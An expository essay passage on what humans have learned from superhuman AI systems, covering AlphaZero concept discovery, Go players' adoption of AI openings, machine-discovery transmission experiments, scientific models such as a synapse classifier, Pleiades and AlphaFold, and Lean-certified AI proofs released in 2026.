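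Where there is no short rule, no explanation can supply one. But in a real case it is hard to be sure that no short rule exists, because a rule's length depends on the concepts available for stating it. In the Island Game, the idea of a pair lets a player state the two-move win in a single sentence instead of working through her opponent's replies one by one. A new concept can therefore make existing knowledge usable, and an alien concept in a model might do this for people if somebody managed to teach it to them. A new concept wouldn't help the doctor, because the example defines the signs as independent and equally weak. Nobody knows whether any concept would make the 500-move wins in chess manageable.

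## What people have learned from superhuman chess and Go programs

AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself and never saw a human game, so nothing in its training favoured the concepts people use. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues nevertheless found many of those concepts inside it (*Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, 2022).

AlphaZero has two parts. A neural network takes a position and produces a probability for each possible move, along with an estimate of who will win. A search procedure uses the network repeatedly to explore how the game might continue. McGrath and colleagues examined only the network, by fitting linear probes to its activity. Conventional chess programs have human concepts written into them, so the researchers didn't need people to label the positions. Stockfish 8, for example, has formulas that score a position for threats, material (the value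 of each side's pieces) and other things players care about. The researchers used these formulas and 116 concepts they programmed themselves, such as whether a player still has both bishops. They fitted the probes on up to 100,000 positions from human games, tested them on other positions, and repeated this for every layer and for different stages of training.

For many concepts, probes did poorly at every layer for about the first 32,000 of a million training steps. After that, accuracy rose through the early layers and levelled off at around layer 10 of 20. Probes also did poorly on the raw position and on the untrained network, so their later success reflects something the network learned. According to The Decoder, AlphaZero first learned the value of the pieces, then picked up basic opening knowledge in a burst, and then refined its openings. Its play developed differently from human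 chess over history, starting with different openings and including a greater variety of moves.

So a model can be far stronger than any person and still have many human-understandable concepts, even if it learned without human examples. But the researchers could only find concepts they had a formula for, and their accuracy in detecting these stopped improving halfway through the network. They suggest that the later layers either select moves or compute features outside their list. If AlphaZero has concepts that people don't, they may be in those later layers.

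For a few concepts, AlphaZero's internal activity matched Stockfish's formulas more closely as training went on, and then less closely. This happened with threats as AlphaZero became stronger. Material also became harder to predict from the later layers after about 100,000 training steps. These declines may not be the falling half of Olah's curve, because Stockfish's formulas are only rough versions of what players know. McGrath and colleagues looked at the positions where a probe for Stockfish's overall score made its largest errors. In 12 of them the probe's score was much more favourable to White than Stockfish's, and in all 12 White could capture Black's queen. The network's activity apparently reflected the coming loss, while Stockfish's formula did not. Any chess player would also take that loss into account, so in these positions the network was closer to human understanding than the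 formula was.

### Finding a chess concept without a label

An earlier version of this study, *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021), ended with the question of whether researchers could go beyond finding human knowledge and learn something new. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, several of whom had worked on that paper, tried to do this in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023). They looked for concepts in AlphaZero that chess players lack and taught some of them to grandmasters. A journal version, *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, followed in 2025, and Lisa Schut's thesis, *How Machine Learning Models Encode Knowledge* (2025), gives further details.

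Schut and colleagues list three possible sources of superhuman play: computing power, new ways of reasoning with existing knowledge, and knowledge that people don't have. They set the first aside and group the other two as superhuman knowledge. A "new concept" in their study can therefore be a new way of using familiar ideas. Claiming that AlphaZero has such a concept is much weaker than claiming that it contains xeno-representations.

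The researchers began with 1,308 games that AlphaZero played against itself from a wide range of openings. They then compared two late versions of AlphaZero, one slightly stronger than the other, and found 3,974 positions where the two ranked different moves first and the difference mattered according to the stronger version's evaluation. Both versions already played better than any person, so the difference between them was unlikely to be an elementary idea.

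For each position, the researchers ran AlphaZero's search and compared the line of play it chose with worse lines that it had also explored. If the chosen line follows a plan, the concept behind the plan should be more strongly present along that line than along the others. For example, a plan to make the pieces more active should increase "piece activity". The researchers didn't have to know what the concept was. They only had to find a direction *v* in the network's activity that separates the good line from the bad ones:

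minimise ‖*v*‖₁ subject to *v* · *z*⁺(*t*) ≥ *v* · *z*⁻(*t*, *j*) for all *t* ≤ *T* and *j* ≤ *J*

Here *z*⁺(*t*) is the activity *t* moves into the chosen line, and *z*⁻(*t*, *j*) is the activity *t* moves into a worse line that branches off at move *j*. *T* is the length of the chosen line, and *J* is the last move searched for a worse branch, usually *T* − 5. ‖*v*‖₁ is the sum of the numbers in *v*, ignoring minus signs. Keeping this sum small pushes most of those numbers to zero, which leaves a sparse *v* with only the numbers needed to tell the lines apart.

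Suppose the activity has only three numbers. After one move it is (3, 1, 2) in the good line and (1, 1, 3) in the bad one, and after two moves it is (4, 2, 5) and (1, 3, 2). The first number is higher in the good line both times, the second never is, and the third is higher only once. The sparsest direction that separates the lines is therefore (1, 0, 0), which uses the first number alone. (Taken literally, a *v* made entirely of zeros would also satisfy the formula, so a working version has to rule this out, for instance by requiring the good line to score higher by some minimum amount.)

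For plans that work by preventing something, such as the loss of a piece, the researchers reversed the inequality. They ignored pairs of lines that the search rated about equally, since the choice between them could be arbitrary. Using several worse lines for each position leaves fewer directions that fit, so *v* is less likely to be noise or a mixture of several concepts.

They also tested the method on concepts that people already have. On new examples, the inequalities held about 90 to 92 percent of the time for themes from a well-known set of strategic puzzles, and 73 to 77 percent of the time for Stockfish's concepts. Pushing the network's activity along a puzzle theme's vector could make it solve more puzzles on that theme, particularly if the vector had done well on new examples. This is evidence that AlphaZero uses these concepts when it picks a move.

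### Keeping what is teachable and new

Each of these vectors comes from a single position, so many of them may apply nowhere else, and others may represent ideas that every player knows. Schut and colleagues used two filters to find the rest. The first tested whether a weaker network could learn the concept from examples:

1. Find other positions in which the inequalities hold for the same *v*. These are prototypes of the concept.
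2. Look through earlier versions of AlphaZero for a student that doesn't have the concept yet. They took the latest version that agreed with the finished AlphaZero on the best move in fewer than 20 percent of the prototypes set aside for testing.
3. Train the student on the remaining prototypes to match AlphaZero's probabilities for each move.
4. Test it on the prototypes it hasn't seen, and compare it with a student that trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games.

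In the cases that Schut presents, students trained on prototypes learned much faster than students trained on random positions, and they improved more even when tested on random positions. After 50 passes through a small set of prototypes, they reached a level that had taken AlphaZero at least tens of thousands of training steps by self-play.

This filter removed 97.6 percent of the candidates, but that figure doesn't measure how many of AlphaZero's concepts are unteachable. Schut attributes it to the rule for choosing a student, so a candidate could apparently fail because earlier versions of the network already had the concept. Other candidates presumably failed because they were never general concepts.

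The second filter compared AlphaZero's games with human ones. The researchers fed positions from both kinds of game to AlphaZero's network and worked out the main directions along which its activity varied in each case. They then checked which set of directions was better at reconstructing *v*:

novelty = min ‖*v* − (β₁*h*₁ + … + βₖ*h*ₖ)‖² − min ‖*v* − (γ₁*a*₁ + … + γₖ*a*ₖ)‖²

The *h*'s are the main directions for human games and the *a*'s are those for AlphaZero's games. The multipliers β and γ are chosen to bring the sum as close as possible to *v*. Suppose *v* is (1, 2, 2). If the human directions cover only the first two numbers, the best reconstruction misses the final 2, for a squared error of 4. If AlphaZero's directions cover the last two numbers, the reconstruction misses only the 1, for a squared error of 1. The novelty score is the difference, 3. Schut and colleagues kept a concept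 only if AlphaZero's directions did better for every number of directions *k* that they tried. This removed 27.1 percent of the concepts that had passed the first filter. Out of every 1,000 original candidates, about 24 passed the first filter and 17 or 18 passed both.

The researchers used a similar comparison to decide which layers to search. They recorded the network's activity for 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and the same number from human games, then calculated the rank of each set of records, which is the number of independent directions needed to reproduce them all. (Points on a flat sheet of paper have rank two, however many there are.) At layer 19, the last before the network splits into one part that chooses moves and another that estimates the result, the rank was 8,269 for AlphaZero's games and 7,857 for human games. The raw positions from AlphaZero's games were no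 more varied than those from human games, with a rank of 728 compared with 730. Schut and colleagues treat rank as a rough stand-in for the number of concepts and take the difference at layer 19 as a sign that AlphaZero's games contain concepts that human games don't.

The difference is only about 5 percent, and it has other possible explanations. The network trained on AlphaZero's own games, so it may distinguish such positions more finely because it has seen so many of them. An independent direction also need not be a concept. Both comparisons are based on games people have played, which do not reflect everything people know. A grandmaster might understand an idea but rarely get a chance to use it.

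### Teaching four grandmasters

A network had learned these concepts, but that doesn't guarantee that a person could. Schut and colleagues therefore recruited four of the world's best players, all of them current or former world champions. The study had three rounds:

1. Each grandmaster tried to find the best move in a set of prototypes, four for each of three or four concepts.
2. They saw the line that AlphaZero had calculated for each of those positions.
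3. They tried new prototypes of the same concepts.

Nobody told them what the concepts were or which puzzles belonged together. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. The researchers reported the percentages below, and the puzzle counts in brackets are calculated from them.

| Grandmaster | Before | After | Puzzles in each test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% (0) | 42% (5) | 12 |
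| 2 | 33% (4) | 58% (7) | 12 |
| 3 | 25% (3) | 42% (5) | 12 |
| 4 | 38% (6) | 44% (7) | 16 |

All four improved, and together they went from 13 to 24 correct answers out of 52. Across the 13 concepts they worked on, their scores rose on eight, stayed the same on three and fell on two.

With so few puzzles, chance could account for much of the improvement. Schut reports an average improvement of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. But if each concept counts as one observation, the standard error is at least 0.3, because scores rose eight times, stayed level three times and fell twice. The average improvement is still about 2.7 times that standard error, which would be unusual by chance. A cruder test that counts only whether scores rose or fell gives weaker evidence, because a split at least as uneven as eight to two would happen by chance about 11 percent of the time.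 The first grandmaster also accounts for five of the 11 extra correct answers. The others improved from 13 out of 40 to 19.

Even if the improvement is real, the concepts may not have caused it. The grandmasters had just spent hours on strange positions from AlphaZero's games and had seen the answers, so they might have learned to look for the sort of move an engine plays, whatever the concept. Schut acknowledges this but doubts that it explains much, because top players already work with engines regularly. She adds that this kind of learning would be valuable too. That is a good answer if the aim is only to help chess players, but it doesn't help show that the vectors picked out something worth teaching.

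The researchers could have tested this by showing some of the grandmasters random positions from AlphaZero's games, as they did with the student networks. Without such a group, the study can't meet Michie's ultra-strong criterion. The researchers also taught the grandmasters only through examples. They used the concept vectors to choose the examples, and the grandmasters had to work out for themselves what the examples had in common.

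The scores may also understate what the grandmasters learned. In the last round they often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes and then played something else, which counted as wrong. Schut suspects they fell back on the strategies they knew best. A player who does this has still failed to use the knowledge, even if she has understood it.

The filters limit the result more than the sample size does. The grandmasters saw only concepts that a weaker network had learned from a few examples, so the study didn't test whether people could learn the rejected ones. Some of those might be impossible for people to learn and others easy, since teaching a network is quite different from teaching a grandmaster. Researchers would have to try teaching people some of the rejected concepts to find out. A good club player might also have learned nothing from the puzzles that helped these four grandmasters.

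In a puzzle for one of these concepts, White has a bishop to bring into play. The grandmaster moved it straight to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved it to a square where Black could chase it away with a pawn, and only then retreated it to the natural square. This detour draws the pawn forward and weakens the cover around Black's king, though it looks like a waste of time. In one of the lines that follow, White gives up the queen for a knight and a bishop and comes out better, but the same sacrifice loses if the pawn hasn't moved. When the grandmaster saw AlphaZero's line, he called the detour "clever" and correctly explained what it provoked. Grandmasters who worked on this concept solved none of its four puzzles before the teaching and two out of four afterwards.

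In another prototype, White's queen and rooks are aimed at Black's weakened king, and most players would continue the attack. AlphaZero instead starts regrouping its pieces on the other side of the board. This relieves the pressure on the king and gives Black time to respond, but Schut and colleagues report that it is the only plan that keeps White's advantage. They describe the concept roughly as manoeuvring pieces across the whole board, and warn that any such label oversimplifies it.

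Chess players have words for every idea in these examples, including provoking weaknesses, sacrificing the queen and regrouping. The grandmasters were surprised that AlphaZero used these ideas in positions where they had been trained to do something else. Schut and colleagues suspect that this is the main difference between AlphaZero and people, who learn early which ideas go with which positions and then find it hard to ignore what they have learned. If they are right, the study found concepts that people can learn but hadn't formed. It gives no sign of a concept that people can't learn, though a method that selects for teachability would be unlikely to find one.

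### Go players after AlphaGo

Chess players also learned from AlphaZero by studying its games, without anyone examining its internals. For example, they noticed that it often advanced the pawns at the edges of the board. Go players have learned from programs this way on a much larger scale, and records of professional games show how their play changed.

Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, analysed more than 5.8 million moves by professional Go players between 1950 and 2021. To measure the quality of each move, they used a superhuman Go program to compare the player's chance of winning after that move with the chance after the program's preferred move. Players began to make significantly better decisions after superhuman programs appeared. They also played more moves that hadn't appeared in earlier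 games, and these new moves became associated with better decisions. Shin and colleagues suggest that the programs encouraged players to break with tradition and explore.

Because a program judged the moves, players who imitated programs would have scored well. The measure is still reasonable, because these programs are so much stronger than people that their judgment is usually right. But it doesn't distinguish a player who worked out why a move is good from one who copied it. A move copied from a program also counts as new the first time a professional plays it.

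Choi, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *The dual edges of AI*, looked at *joseki*, the standard sequences with which players open the fighting in a corner of the board. Go players developed these over centuries, and a good one leaves both sides with equal chances. Choi and colleagues defined a pattern as the first eight alternating moves in a corner and followed its popularity through professional games from 2003 to 2021. They compared play before and after February 2017, when Leela became the first strong AI program that professionals could use themselves. (AlphaGo had beaten Lee Sedol a year earlier, but it wasn't available to the public.)

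Professionals had been refining *joseki* for a very long time, but within a few years they replaced much of what they knew with something better. The most popular old patterns quickly became obsolete. Of the five patterns that players used most after 2017, four had hardly ever appeared before. The most popular went from practically zero to 18.7 percent of the total soon after Leela's release. By the programs' estimates, the new patterns were also fairer to both sides than the old ones.

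Professionals' choices of patterns also became more alike. For 15 years the four most popular patterns had accounted for between 8 and 13 percent of the total, and after 2017 this rose to 37 percent. The sum of the squared shares of all the patterns, another measure of concentration, rose from about 0.005, the value for 200 equally popular patterns, to 0.05, the value for 20. This fits with the increase in new moves that Shin and colleagues found, because players can all abandon the old patterns and choose the same replacements. If the programs' evaluation of a pattern is wrong, most professionals will now share the mistake.

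The programs give a probability of winning for each move but no reasons, so players could copy the new patterns without understanding them. Choi and colleagues found that the strongest tenth of professionals changed their play more than the weakest tenth. By 2021 the ten most popular patterns made up 66.8 percent of the strongest players' choices and 52.6 percent of the weakest players'. Choi and colleagues conclude that stronger players are better able to work out why a program's moves are good. This is plausible, since an opponent can depart from a pattern at any point, and a player who has only memorised it won't know how to respond.

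But copying could produce the same difference. Eight moves are easy to memorise, and the strongest players may prepare more thoroughly. Choi and colleagues also found that players now spend less time on the standard patterns and save it for later in the game, where they can't prepare with a program. They would do this whether they had memorised the patterns or understood them. A better test would be whether players who use the new patterns still find good replies when the opponent leaves the pattern early.

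Copying a program's moves is enough to improve a player's openings, but it won't help people check the program or apply the lesson in a new situation.

The Go players improved using only a program's moves and winning probabilities, which any user can see, so it is unclear how much interpretability adds. In chess, researchers looked inside AlphaZero and found a way to choose examples that belong together, which might save a student a lot of time. But nobody has yet compared the two ways of learning, and the grandmasters might have learned as much by going through AlphaZero's games on their own.

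### Passing on a machine's discovery

An experiment can separate copying from understanding, which is hard to do from game records. Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues (2025), in *Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries*, gave 1,155 people a game in which they moved along the links of a small network. Each link added or removed points, from −50 to +400, and players had ten moves to score as many points as possible. The best strategy was to accept losses at the start, because only the links with losses led to those worth 400. People tend to avoid immediate losses, so the researchers expected few players to find this strategy.

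The researchers divided the players into 30 populations, each with five generations of eight players. Fifteen populations were entirely human. In the other 15, three members of the first generation were machines that learned by trial and error. During five minutes of practice, the people practiced on six networks and the machines on 1,000.

Players in later generations saw the average scores of five players from the previous generation and chose one to learn from. They knew that some of the earlier players might be machines, but not which ones. They watched their chosen player's moves, repeated them, and then tried the same network on their own. Finally they solved new networks, and the next generation could learn from their solutions. Since every network was different, a player who only memorised the moves would have gained nothing.

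Of the 600 people in the all-human populations, one discovered the best strategy, and four others learned it from that player. In the populations with machines, 90 percent of the next generation chose to learn from a machine, and people picked up the strategy in all 15 populations. In nine of them, some players were still using it in the last generation, long after the machines had gone. In the other six, it died out. The generation that learned directly from the machines scored about 405 points more than the same generation in the all-human populations. By the last generation, the advantage had fallen to about 229 points.

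Many of these people understood the strategy they were using. When the researchers asked players to describe their strategy, 30 to 50 percent in each later generation mentioned accepting losses on purpose. Almost nobody in the all-human populations did, except in the one where someone had found the strategy. Players never saw the previous generation's descriptions, so those who mentioned the principle had worked it out from watching moves. Others may have followed the strategy without being able to state it.

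Brinkmann and colleagues also ran a computer simulation that varied how hard a strategy was to discover and to pass on. Machines made a lasting difference only when people were unlikely to find the strategy themselves but could learn it from each other without too much difficulty. The benefit also depended on learners choosing the most successful players to learn from, and it disappeared when they chose at random.

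The experiment is good evidence that people can preserve a machine's discovery without the machine. But this discovery was easy to preserve because "Take losses early to reach the big rewards" is a short rule built from familiar concepts, like the family-tree rule that Metagol found. People needed a machine to find it only because they were unlikely to try it in five minutes. Even so, six of the 15 populations lost it within a few generations. They might have kept it if players had been able to pass on their written descriptions as well as their moves. A strategy as complicated as the three-move win in the Island Game would probably have been lost sooner.

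The players could also see who had done best and learn from that person. Go professionals are in roughly the same position when they use a program that estimates the chance of winning after every move. An executive with a new theory of her market has no such feedback. Even where a machine's success is obvious, people may not be able to learn from it. Brinkmann and colleagues give the example of AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins far better than people can but has not yet given them new intuitions about how proteins fold.

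## What scientists and mathematicians have learned from models

It is easy to learn from a machine in chess and Go because anyone can see who won. Science offers fewer such cases. In 2021, a contributor to an AI safety forum remarked that there were no very compelling domains in which machine-learning systems understand important things in ways people can't. Someone replied with the example of a network that uses electron microscope images of brain tissue to identify which chemical a nerve cell uses to send signals, although people see no obvious cue in the images.

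### What the synapse classifier was using

Nerve cells pass signals at junctions called synapses, where one cell releases a chemical called a neurotransmitter that excites or inhibits the next. Researchers can trace the connections in a fruit fly's brain from electron microscope images, but the images don't directly show which transmitter a cell releases. Identifying it with molecular methods can take weeks per cell type, and researchers knew it for only about 700 of the roughly 7,000 types in the central brain. Eckstein, Bates and colleagues (2024), in *Neurotransmitter classification from electron microscopy images at synaptic sites in Drosophila melanogaster*, trained a network to predict the transmitters of the remaining types from the images. The training labels came from the molecular work, so nobody had to recognise a transmitter by eye.

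The network takes an image of a cube of tissue 640 nanometres across, centred on a synapse, and classifies the synapse as using one of six transmitters. Random guessing would be right 17 percent of the time. On about 40,000 synapses from cells it hadn't trained on, the network averaged 87 percent, and a vote among each cell's synapses gave the right answer for 94 percent of cells. On images of a second fly's brain, the figures were 78 and 91 percent. To check that the network wasn't recognising the part of the brain instead of the transmitter, the researchers also trained it on some regions and tested it on others, and accuracy stayed high.

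Heat maps of the parts of an image that mattered were no help, because the highlighted areas were too large and variable. The researchers got further by comparing pairs of images:

1. They trained a second network to turn a real image of one kind of synapse into a convincing fake of another kind, leaving irrelevant things such as the angle of the synapse alone.
2. They kept the pairs in which the classifier assigned the real image to the original transmitter and the fake to the new one.
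3. They looked for the smallest patch that, copied from the real image into the fake, switched the classifier's answer back.
4. They went through the pairs by eye and noted differences that appeared in both directions. For example, turning GABA into acetylcholine brightened the gap between the two cells, and turning acetylcholine into GABA darkened it.

This gave at least one visible difference for every pair of transmitters. To check that the differences weren't artifacts of the second network, people who didn't know the predicted transmitter outlined the relevant structures in 222 real images. Acetylcholine synapses did have a brighter gap than GABA and glutamate synapses. Glutamate synapses had larger vesicles (the sacs that hold the transmitter) than GABA synapses. They also had a darker T-bar (a structure at the release site) than acetylcholine synapses.

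So people can now describe some of the cues, and none of them is strange. Experts already use vesicle shape to tell excitatory from inhibitory synapses in larger animals. But these cues are differences between averages, and they don't show that a person could identify the transmitter at a single synapse. Some of the changes in vesicle size were smaller than one pixel, and Eckstein and colleagues say they would be nearly impossible to notice without paired images. A person looking through a microscope is probably in much the same position as the doctor with 401 weak signs. The size comparison also treated vesicles from the same synapse as independent, with more than 1,000 vesicles for each transmitter, which may make the difference look more certain than it is.

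Neuroscientists have learned more from the network's predictions than from its cues. Eckstein and colleagues used the network to predict the transmitter of about 137,000 cells and found that brain cells that develop together mostly use the same fast-acting transmitter. Other researchers had shown this in the fly's nerve cord, but nobody knew whether it held in the brain. The team didn't need to look inside the network to find this short, general rule, but they relied on its predictions being accurate. That isn't guaranteed, since the network was right about only a third of the cell types known to use serotonin.

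The example is therefore only a partial answer to the forum remark. The network does something useful that people can't, but apparently it does so by measuring brightness and size more precisely than they can.

### Replacing part of a network with a formula

A formula is about the most compact thing anyone can extract from a network. The usual method is symbolic regression, in which a program tries combinations of variables, constants and operations such as division and squaring, and looks for a formula that fits well. If a network's output is 16, 4 and 1 at distances of 1, 2 and 4, the program should find 16/*r*², where *r* is the distance. A longer formula could fit noisy data more closely, so the program also penalizes length.

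A search like this quickly becomes hopeless when a network has thousands of inputs. In *Discovering Symbolic Models from Deep Learning with Inductive Biases* (2020), Miles Cranmer and colleagues dealt with this by building the network in parts. One part takes two particles at a time and produces a short list of numbers. Another adds up the lists for each particle and predicts how that particle will move. Training also pushed the network to use as few of these numbers as possible. In simulations with a known force between particles, the numbers encoded that force, and symbolic regression recovered the law.

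The researchers then applied the method to a simulation of dark matter, where there was no known formula to recover. They trained a network to predict the density of matter around a clump from the properties of neighbouring clumps, then used symbolic regression to turn the network into a new formula. The formula was less accurate than the network on clumps like those used in training, but more accurate on clumps unlike them.

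An astronomer can use such a formula without the network, test it on new data and ask why it has the form it does. But the researchers had designed the network to make a formula easy to find. It handled particles in pairs, which suits forces that act between pairs. If the behaviour had depended on hundreds of particles at once, there might have been no short formula to extract.

### A marker for Alzheimer's disease

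Biology rarely produces laws like that, but researchers can look for something to measure. *Human whole epigenome modelling for clinical applications with Pleiades* (Niki, Nalmpantis and colleagues, 2025) describes Pleiades, a DNA model with 7 billion parameters that also takes in methylation, the small chemical tags on DNA that affect which genes are active. Dying cells release fragments of DNA into the blood, and a classifier built on Pleiades uses these fragments to detect Alzheimer's disease.

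*Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, examines what the classifier relied on. Linear probes showed that Pleiades represents both a fragment's methylation and its length. A sparse autoencoder then split the model's activity into features, and nine of them accounted for most of the classifier's performance. All nine closely tracked fragment length. This was surprising because earlier research had linked Alzheimer's to methylation and not to length.

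The researchers tested the idea without the model. They computed seven measures of fragment length, such as the average, in each of 354 regions of DNA, which gave 2,478 candidates. They kept the 11 that were useful in at least 90 of 100 resamplings of the data and combined them in a simple weighted formula. They trained the formula on data from 81 people, about half of whom had Alzheimer's, and tested it on 25 people from a separate study.

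The score is the probability that the formula ranks a randomly chosen patient above a randomly chosen healthy person, so 0.5 is guessing.

| Measurements used | Score on the 25 new people | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Fragment length | 0.78 | 0.56 to 0.95 |
| Methylation | 0.55 | 0.29 to 0.79 |
| Types of cell the fragments came from | 0.54 | 0.31 to 0.78 |
| All three | 0.84 | 0.66 to 0.97 |

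With so few people, the intervals are very wide. Fragment length probably does better than guessing, but perhaps only slightly, and its lead over methylation may be partly luck. The formula scored 0.51 on people with Parkinson's disease, which suggests it isn't just detecting any brain disease.

Goodfire also warns that the model may have learned an artifact of how the data were collected. For example, if one group's blood had waited longer in the laboratory, its DNA might have broken up differently. Only data from new patients and laboratory work can settle this. Looking inside the model can't, because such an artifact could be as useful for predicting the diagnosis as a real sign of disease.

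It is also unclear how much of Pleiades' ability the 11 measurements capture. The trade publication GEN reports that the full model has an 89 percent success rate at detecting early Alzheimer's and Parkinson's, or 97 percent when combined with protein markers, but these rates aren't directly comparable with the scores in the table. The measurements aren't ready for doctors to use, but for now they give researchers a reason to study something they might otherwise have ignored. Cancer researchers already studied fragment length, and the model indicated where else to apply the concept.

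Other biological models have yielded less. *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic* (2026) examined two models of gene activity in single cells, Geneformer and scGPT, and extracted more than 100,000 features. Many matched known biology, but they revealed little about which genes control which others, which is what biologists would most like to know. When an experiment altered a protein that switches genes on and off, the features responded to the cell's overall change of state, not to the particular genes the protein controls. The researchers concluded that the limit lay in the models themselves. If they are right, better interpretability tools wouldn't help, because the models never learned what biologists hoped to find.

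### Accurate predictions without a principle

AlphaFold predicts how a protein folds. A protein is a chain of amino acids, and its shape largely determines what it does, but finding the shape by experiment can take months. AlphaFold compares the chain with related chains from other species. If two positions tend to change together, they probably touch in the folded protein. A network trained on known structures uses many such clues to predict where each atom goes, often to within about the width of an atom. AlphaFold also gives a confidence score for each part of the structure. A public database holds more than 200 million of these predictions.

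Any biologist can look up a protein in AlphaFold's database and design an experiment to test the predicted structure, but she still can't look at a new chain and predict the fold herself. People already knew that positions in a protein that change together over evolution tend to be close together in the fold, and AlphaFold hasn't provided a new principle that is as useful.

Brinkmann and colleagues class AlphaFold's knowledge as a machine discovery that people can neither learn nor preserve. The evidence doesn't support so strong a claim. AlphaFold was trained to predict accurate structures, not to find a rule that a biologist could remember, so the lack of such a rule in its output is weak evidence that none exists. But folding may well depend on thousands of small influences that no short rule can replace, in which case biologists will keep looking up predicted structures.

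### How a proof can be certified without being understood

In 2026 it became clear that people can have a mathematical proof, and even know that it is correct, without understanding the reasons it gives. Giving the reasons for a result is the purpose of a proof, which makes it seem like the opposite of an AlphaFold prediction.

Lean is a programming language for writing proofs so precisely that a computer can check them. For example, a proof that two even numbers add up to an even number could start by defining an even number as twice some whole number. If *a* = 2*j* and *b* = 2*k*, then *a* + *b* = 2(*j* + *k*), which is also twice a whole number. Lean checks that each line follows from the definitions and the earlier lines. It can do the same for a proof with a million lines, without anyone having to follow the argument. According to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*,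 the proofs of ten results on open problems that OpenAI published in August 2026 filled 249 pages. A mathematician who trusts Lean can read only the statements of the results and the definitions they use.

She does have to read those carefully. If the code had defined an even number as a multiple of four, Lean would still have accepted the proof, since the sum of two multiples of four is also a multiple of four. But the proof would have been about multiples of four instead of even numbers.

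The written paper can also differ from the code. In September 2026 OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations for fluid motion always have well-behaved solutions. Its model produced a proof that solutions can break down, and a Lean version came with it. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* reports that the model took about 88 hours to develop the solution, and that putting it into Lean and verifying it took another 17.

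A team led by Anders Hansen at the University of Cambridge compared the paper with the code, and *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026) reports that the code is not a faithful translation of the paper. In one lemma (a smaller result used to prove the main one), the paper claims a stronger estimate than the code proves. Suppose the paper claims that some quantity is below 5, but the code proves only that it is below 10. If a later step in the paper needs the quantity to be below 7, the code does not certify that step, even if it reaches the same conclusion by another route.

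This probably doesn't invalidate the result. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen thinks the code does contain a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. But readers can be sure only of the proof in computer code, not the one written for them to read.

### What mathematicians have made of the October manuscripts

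On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 more manuscripts from an unreleased model, covering 372 groups of related results. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that an average result used roughly as much computing power as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that mathematicians expect to need months or years to understand all the manuscripts.

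About 42 percent of the main results come with a Lean proof, so people have to check the rest by reading them. Within a day, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because a sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on. It also revised 14 others. Lean catches this kind of error, provided the code matches the paper. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but also expects some of the proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones.

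Mathematicians have found the manuscripts hard to read. OpenAI's guide to them runs to about 40 pages of summaries, and one mathematician called even that overwhelming, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, who specialises in Lean, looked at 30 manuscripts in his area of number theory. He thought seven were relevant, and found only one with a formal verification. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University dismissed some of the texts as AI slop, while Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile found that the ones he read were better at citing other people's work. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician says a senior colleague found one of his favourite problems among those solved but couldn't make sense of the paper,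 and said that as a journal editor he would have thrown it away.

This colleague was well prepared to learn from the model because he knew the problem, cared about it and had the full argument. His trouble was probably not a concept that humans can't describe, since every new idea in a valid proof must be defined in terms of earlier ones, and readers can trace it back to ideas they know. But a chain of 10,000 clear steps can be as hard to take in as a chess tablebase, especially if nothing indicates which ten steps matter. Bad writing, which good editors can fix, may also be a large part of the problem.

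Mathematicians want to understand proofs partly because a method that settles one problem often helps with others. Someone who knows only that a statement is true can't learn the method from that. Knowing where the method fails would help too. Resident's *The Day Artificial Intelligence Challenged the Greatest Minds in Mathematics* (2026) reports that OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems. If each of the 372 groups settles one of them, the published results cover about 9 percent, though OpenAI chose which to publish. Sutherland wants OpenAI to release the unsolved problems as well. OpenAI has published ten summaries of the model's reasoning, which may give some idea of how it reached those results, but most of the collection has no such summary.

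The largest claims are still unsettled. On 26 October OpenAI announced three further results, including one on Yang–Mills theory, part of the mathematics behind particle physics. Hindustan Times reports that the proof is 1,147 pages long and that OpenAI is withholding it while five physicists decide what to do with it. Other people can't check the proof or learn from it until they can see it.

### When a short description exists

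What people have learned in these cases depends on whether someone found a description short enough to apply. An astronomer can use the dark matter formula, and a laboratory can compute 11 numbers from a blood sample, without the original network. Nobody has a description that short for AlphaFold or for the longest of the new proofs.

The physicist Matthew Schwartz doubts that short descriptions capture what matters. His example in *Should artificial intelligence be interpretable to humans?* (Schwartz, 2022) is the top quark, which decays almost at once, so physicists have to recognise it from its decay products. They traditionally look among these for traces of another particle, the W boson. Networks trained on simulated collisions do much better. Researchers can extract a few simple measurements from such a network, but Schwartz argues that the network always does better than those measurements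 alone, that this extra performance is the source of its power, and that the gap will grow.

He may well be right about top quarks, but "always" is too strong, since the dark matter formula outperformed the network it came from on unfamiliar clumps. A short description leaves out detail, some of which may be a quirk of the training data. Even where the network performs better, a better measurement is useful to a physicist who isn't trying to outperform it.

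Schwartz also points out that physicists value symmetries partly because they make the laws easier for people to handle. The laws work the same whether or not anyone has noticed the symmetry, so a model with plenty of memory may work without this simplification. People who want one may have to find it themselves, using the model's answers as data, as Eckstein and colleagues did when they found the rule about cells that develop together.

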